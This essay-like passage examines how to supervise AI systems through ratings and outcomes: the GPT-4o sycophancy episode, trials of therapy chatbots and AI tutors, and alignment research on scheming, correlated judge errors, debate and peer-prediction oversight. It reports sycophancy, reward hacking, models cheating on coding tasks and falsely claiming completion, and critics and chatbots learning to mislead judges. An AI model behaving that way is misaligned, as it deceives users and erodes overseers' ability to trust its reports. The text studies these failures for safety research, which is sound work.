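The quickest thing a user can report is whether they liked the reply. ChatGPT collects this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on those buttons. It thought that this, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

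OpenAI had run tests before the release, but none specifically for sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the quantitative results.

The episode shows that approval and expert judgement can differ, but not how users fared, because nobody measured that. The lettings agent who feared the phone might well have pressed thumbs-up for a reply that offered only sympathy. A thumbs-down can also mislead, because a reply that gets him to make an awkward call may annoy him that day but help him within a month. A developer has to ask him again later to tell these cases apart.

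### Asking again after several weeks

Following up might mean asking the lettings agent whether he now answers his phone, or asking a user with depression to repeat the PHQ-9 after eight weeks. Many people won't reply, and that can make the worse of two chatbots look like the better one. Suppose each chatbot has 1,000 users.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who improve | 600 | 500 |
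| Improved users who reply | 240 (40%) | 200 (40%) |
| Other users who reply | 120 (30%) | 50 (10%) |
| Share of replies reporting improvement | 67% | 80% |

Version B helps 100 fewer people but looks better by 13 percentage points, because its disappointed users have deleted the app and ignore the message. More users would not fix this, but the developer could pick a random sample of those who didn't reply and try much harder to reach them, for example by paying them to answer. Clinics have the same problem in a milder form. At the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, a receptionist handed every client the questionnaire, but only 4,253 of more than 7,000 clients had a second score.

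Privacy makes follow-up harder. To connect an outcome with a conversation, the developer has to keep a record of who said what, and the conversation may be about suicide or an affair. Lagerberg and colleagues made patients' ratings anonymous to protect them, so they could not track any patient across ratings. A compromise is to ask for consent, label each user with a random code and separately store the key that links codes to users. Some users will still decline, and they may be the ones with the most sensitive information to protect.

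The questionnaire may also leave out what the person cares about. *Deterioration in mental health*, a study of patients' own accounts, found that an overwhelming sense of depletion was central to getting worse. It recommends asking about relationships and daily functioning as well as symptoms. But fewer people will reply if the questionnaire is too long.

Complete, honest answers still don't show what caused a change. Random assignment addresses this problem because other causes, such as a new job or medication, should be about equally common in both groups.

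### What randomised trials add

The 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built to treat mental health problems, shows why the comparison group matters. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to four weeks with the chatbot or to a waiting list. Eight weeks after the start, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, a difference of 3.7. Without the waiting list, the developers might have credited the chatbot with the full 7.9 points.

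That is still a large effect, about four times what progress feedback adds to ordinary therapy on the same scale. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, which may affect how they feel and what they report. The trial also can't show whether Therabot's particular methods helped or whether any attentive chatbot would have done as well. Researchers would have to compare Therabot with another chatbot to find out.

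Pupils' test scores are a more objective measure of outcome than symptom questionnaires. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported conflicting results in 2026.

| Trial | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* | Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of a Gemini tutor | Maths scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |
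| Oreopoulos and Low, *One Click Away* | Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without the tutor |
| Liu and others, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* | Courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university | Final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, comparing sections of the same course |

The trials used different tutors, pupils and tests, so they can't show why their results differed. In Tennessee, one likely reason is that pupils seldom used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, a teacher directed the tutor's use, while university students may have let the tutor do work they needed to do themselves, though that is a guess. None of these reasons concerns the quality of individual replies. A judge could give all three tutors excellent marks for clear, patient explanations and have no way of knowing that one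 was hardly used and another was associated with lower grades.

Averages can also hide differences between pupils. In Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained most, so a school that wants to help pupils who have fallen behind would need to look at their results separately.

### Combining quick ratings with slower outcomes

A developer can't run an eight-week trial for every small change, but also can't safely rely on ratings alone. It can use ratings every day and measure outcomes on a sample to find out which ratings to trust.

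The developer of a chatbot for people with mild depression could have a judge score conversations against a rubric within minutes, and use those scores to compare drafts and catch obvious faults. Every three months, the developer could also invite 5,000 randomly chosen users to join a study. Half would get the current version and half a version with one deliberate change. All would complete a symptom questionnaire at the start and after eight weeks. If 60% reply, each group would have 1,500 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.08, the effect of progress feedback on independent questionnaires, would take about 4,900 replies in total.

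After three rounds, the developer might have results like these invented ones, in standard deviations.

| Change to the chatbot | Rubric score | User approval | Symptoms improved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the user more | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.12 |
| Asks about goals before advising | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Gives longer explanations | +0.40 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

The developer would then stop using approval as a reward, cut the rubric's points for explanation and add points for asking about goals. The rubric would still be fast, but its weights would now depend partly on what helped people. Three comparisons are too few to set the weights precisely, so the developer should adjust them gradually and keep testing.

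Skipping the random assignment and correlating each rubric item with recovery among ordinary users would be easier. With 3,000 replies, even a correlation of 0.05 would be detectable. But cooperative users could produce such correlations, as cooperative patients could in therapy, so the correlations are useful for choosing what to test next but are a poor basis for changing the reward.

If users return every week, the developer can also use their answers to notice when an individual is getting worse, as clinics do. The clinical evidence suggests that a warning alone will achieve little. The chatbot should ask what has gone wrong, and a trained person should be able to take over.

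The developer should also keep training from distorting the outcome score. If the chatbot itself gives the questionnaire and is rewarded for lower symptom scores, it may learn to persuade people that they feel fine. A separate system should send the questions, and the developer should track a second measure, such as days missed from work, that is never used in decisions about the rubric. If symptom scores keep improving from one version to the next while users miss just as many days, the developer should suspect that the chatbot is learning to improve questionnaire scores without helping users.

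## Supervising tasks whose outcome never becomes known

The developer of a counselling chatbot can correct its rubric every few months by asking users how they are. For some work, the outcome comes too late to correct the rubric. Someone who advises a government on the next century's pandemics will die before anyone can score the advice. In AI safety research, the first clear sign of a mistake could be the accident the research was meant to prevent.

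Bowkis and colleagues examine this problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They imagine a company whose AI agents help its researchers study the next, more capable agent. The researchers and agents estimate the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is reassuring, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, but conclude that the estimate could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

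### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that human approval does not show such research is correct. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. And because related models tend to make the same mistakes, a large body of research may contain little independent evidence.

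Research on therapy supports the premise about approval. Bowkis and colleagues' argument requires human judgement to be systematically wrong, and therapists' predictions are better evidence of this than the weak correlation between competence ratings and outcomes, which could also come from noise. Therapists predicted that three of 550 clients would get worse, but 40 did. Nearly all their errors ran in the same direction, so averaging more therapists' predictions would not have helped.

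Many sciences have progressed despite bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Alignment researchers can still learn this way while models are too weak to do great harm. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. People caught both problems. The argument is about later agents, whose mistakes may be harder to catch and may do more harm if they are discovered only in use.

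Training can increase the share of errors that reviewers miss while reducing the number they miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 obvious and 40 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now catch only 28% of the errors, down from 55%. The reports have still improved, because the number of missed errors has fallen from 45 to about 33. But reviewers who used to find 55 errors now find 12 or 13, and may conclude that the work is nearly free of errors. Training does more damage when it also teaches the model new ways to mislead, as it did in the reward hacking experiments.

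Bowkis and colleagues rely mainly on examples when they discuss errors unlike human ones. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show that reviewers miss strange errors more often than familiar ones, which people can overlook because they would have made the same errors themselves.

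The evidence that related models err together is much stronger. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in juries drawn from a single family of models. On one benchmark it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. Errors were still correlated in juries that mixed families. By the formula used earlier for several messages from one user, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges if their errors correlate at 0.95, and to about 1.4 if they correlate at 0.70.

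*SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge juries that could be formed from five small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge of a different design, called a decision model, was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels may have been mistaken, which would make the judges look worse than they were. But without labels, a developer would have seen only that the decision model agreed with the language models' median verdict.

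Shared mistakes matter most when someone has to combine many findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming but all rest on one theory of how agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% beforehand and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, which would make all ten papers uninformative, it falls only to about 5%. By treating the papers as independent, the company would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about 50, even if every paper were sound on its own terms.

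### Training on tasks that someone can check

One remedy is to train a model on tasks with known answers and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks without them, which researchers call generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. The two tasks look related, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about what drives models' behaviour.

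It may also have learned only what the existing tests measure. If those tests miss a certain kind of dishonesty, the training will miss it too. To find out whether the skill has carried over, developers need to judge the new experiment, which they could not do in the first place. According to Bowkis and colleagues, researchers could address this either by developing a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when skills transfer, or by getting better at judging the hard task directly.

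Performance on one task may not predict performance on another that merely looks similar. A role play with an actor closely resembles a therapy session, yet therapists' scores in role plays have sometimes been poor predictors of their scores in real sessions.

Long-range forecasting poses the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that organisers can give more weight to people with good records when they forecast further ahead. Earlier tournaments showed that such records do identify better forecasters on questions that resolve. No one yet knows whether this advantage holds for forecasts decades ahead. Organisers could at least check whether success on six-month questions predicts success on 24-month ones. If the link is already weak at 24 months, they should not rely on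 it for forecasts about 2100.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing research with finished projects whose results appeared after a model's training data ends. Developers could train an older model on various checkable tasks and see which kind of training most improves its work on these projects. This would test whether training generalises to hard problems, but only ones that people have since solved.

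### Splitting up the task or having models argue

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which tries to make hard tasks easier to judge. In decomposition, people judge small parts of the work and a procedure combines their verdicts. In debate, two models argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Their argument should lead the judge to the point that the answer depends on.

A company might split a safety assessment into questions such as whether an experiment's code did what the report describes, whether the sample was large enough, and how much a result from a small model reveals about a large one. An engineer can settle the question about code, but the one about small and large models still calls for judgement, and experts may disagree about it. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting an assessment this way helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they know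 of no existing method that accounts for correlations between the parts when recombining them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to reduce how much a judge has to check. Stronger models work together to narrow their disagreement to a crux that a weaker judge can verify. This method can't reveal an error the models already agree on.

The checks can also go wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If each reviewer misses a fatal flaw 20% of the time, two reviewers will both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but may still both miss it 20% of the time if they tend to miss the same flaws.

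Debate has some recent support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, true or false.

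| Judge | What the judge received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, by weighted vote | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People's gain in accuracy is statistically significant, but their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to rule out a true accuracy of 50% after the debate. The debate group also started ten points lower than the group with one adviser, so it had more room to improve. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance.

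*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed answers to coding and logic problems and another criticised them. The critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

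Those experiments left the models unchanged, but in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate during training. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. Without a critic, the reward rose but accuracy eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic.

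Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also play the critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer with no answer key would not have had to guess when to stop training.

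The critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, and it sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no mathematical answer.

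### Teams of people and AI raters

People and AI raters can also divide the work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's replies. An AI rater split each sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

The people did better, however, on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about (71.3% accuracy against the AI's 60.5%). Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and accuracy rose to 91.3% when they could also read the AI's search results and evidence. When they could see its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The evidence stopped helping as people gained practice, so a team that works well in its first month needs testing again later.

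This is good evidence that people and models make partly different mistakes, which somewhat weakens the worry that human reviewers will miss strange AI errors. But the method sends people only the sentences the AI is unsure about, so it would not catch the AI's confident errors.

It also needs reference answers, which here came from careful human raters. A reader of the team's online summary objected that people's answers vary with context and so are not a fixed truth. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people are still the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to elicit. That reply is reasonable for questions about what people value, but it doesn't help determine whether an agent is scheming, which is a matter of fact.

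### Scoring experts by how well they predict one another

When nobody can check an answer, a supervisor may still be able to check whether one expert can predict another's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this idea to language models. In slides on the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The small circle turns four times, but most people think it turns three. Someone who knows this can often guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three is unlikely to predict that anyone will say four. So a supervisor who can't do the geometry might still identify the expert from these predictions.

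The method for models doesn't ask them for predictions, since a model could predict honestly and lie in its answer. A separate model, which can be small, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's:

score of s = Σ [ log P(answer of t, given answer of s) − log P(answer of t) ]

Here s is the participant being scored, t is another participant, and the sum covers all the other answers and all the predicting models. If reading s's answer raises the estimated probability of t's answer from 20% to 40%, s earns log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that makes the others no easier to predict earns nothing.

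Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. A seven-billion-parameter judge, used in the ordinary way, did less well.

They also prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by lying if the rest are honest. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second proof relaxes this assumption if the pool of participants and predicting models is large and varied enough. Neither proof covers participants who collude.

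Related models often make the same mistakes, so the need for variety is a serious limitation. A shared mistake makes answers easy to predict. Physicists in 1880 could have predicted one another's views on the aether very well, and CBT raters who had all learned to overvalue a tidy agenda could have predicted one another's scores just as well.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested a related method on people. They asked 1,284 participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win a prize for accuracy, some for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of forecasters with excellent records, and some by lottery. Those who tried to match the panel were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole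 range of each forecast, the group matching the panel did slightly worse.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite the proposed method, in which two groups predict each other. The panel had earned its reputation on questions with known outcomes, so this still relied on ground truth indirectly. Karger and colleagues also list ways the method can fail. Forecasters may copy a bias they expect in others, ignore evidence that only they have, settle for an easy guess, or collude.

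*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using such measures on questions that can't be scored in the ordinary way. A forecasting tournament on human extinction has since tried one. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), among top forecasters, the 20% who best predicted other people's forecasts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who predicted them worst put it at 7%. The better predictors may have understood the arguments better, or they may have held more common views. People often assume that others think as they do, and if their own view is common, they will then predict others well whether or not it is right.

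### Objections to learning from therapy

Therapy research offers almost no guidance on deliberate sabotage, because therapists rarely try to deceive the people who rate them, whereas a scheming model would. This is a serious objection to applying the clinical evidence to AI if the worry is sabotage. It matters less for the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which sets scheming aside. Even without scheming, a model can come to mislead its judges because training made misleading replies more likely.

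Therapists and their raters also have similar abilities. A rater can follow everything in a session and has usually treated patients too. But a reviewer of future AI research may face concepts that no human can follow, and carefully worded anchors won't help someone who doesn't understand what they are rating. The clinical results are therefore most relevant to work that people can still follow but find hard to evaluate.

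The objection about outcomes is the most serious. Researchers learned that competence ratings predict recovery weakly by comparing the ratings with patients' symptom questionnaires. If nobody had measured symptoms, the CTRS would still have its manual, trained raters and respectable ICCs, and might seem a great success. Safety researchers may be in that position with their own standards and have no equivalent of the PHQ-9 to check whether those standards predict good outcomes.

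Therapists' work was arguably easier to rate than AI tasks whose outcome never becomes known. The raters understood the work, hardly anyone was trying to fool them, and researchers had decades of patient outcomes to help them improve the scales. If the ratings still predicted outcomes only weakly, ratings made without these advantages deserve more suspicion.

The reply holds for broad expert judgements, such as whether a body of evidence is good enough to justify deploying a model. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on the rating. But it doesn't give an estimate of how accurate such ratings are, and the clinical evidence doesn't imply that experts' ratings of safety research correlate with the truth at 0.17 or less.

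But therapy was harder to judge in one way. A patient's recovery depends on much besides the therapist, such as whether the patient is going through a divorce, so even a perfect measure of the therapist's skill might predict it only weakly. Outside events like these don't affect whether a piece of code contains a bug. Experts who check code or a calculation may do far better than raters of therapy, and the weak clinical correlations are no reason to distrust them.

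Safety researchers could learn more by adapting the clinical test. They could collect about 270 finished projects, enough to detect a correlation of 0.17, and ask reviewers who don't know the later results to rate how well the evidence supports each conclusion. They would then check whether the ratings predicted which conclusions held up. If the ratings didn't, a company would have good reason not to rely on those reviewers' approval when deciding whether to deploy a model. A positive result would be less conclusive, because the sample would contain only questions that someone had settled.
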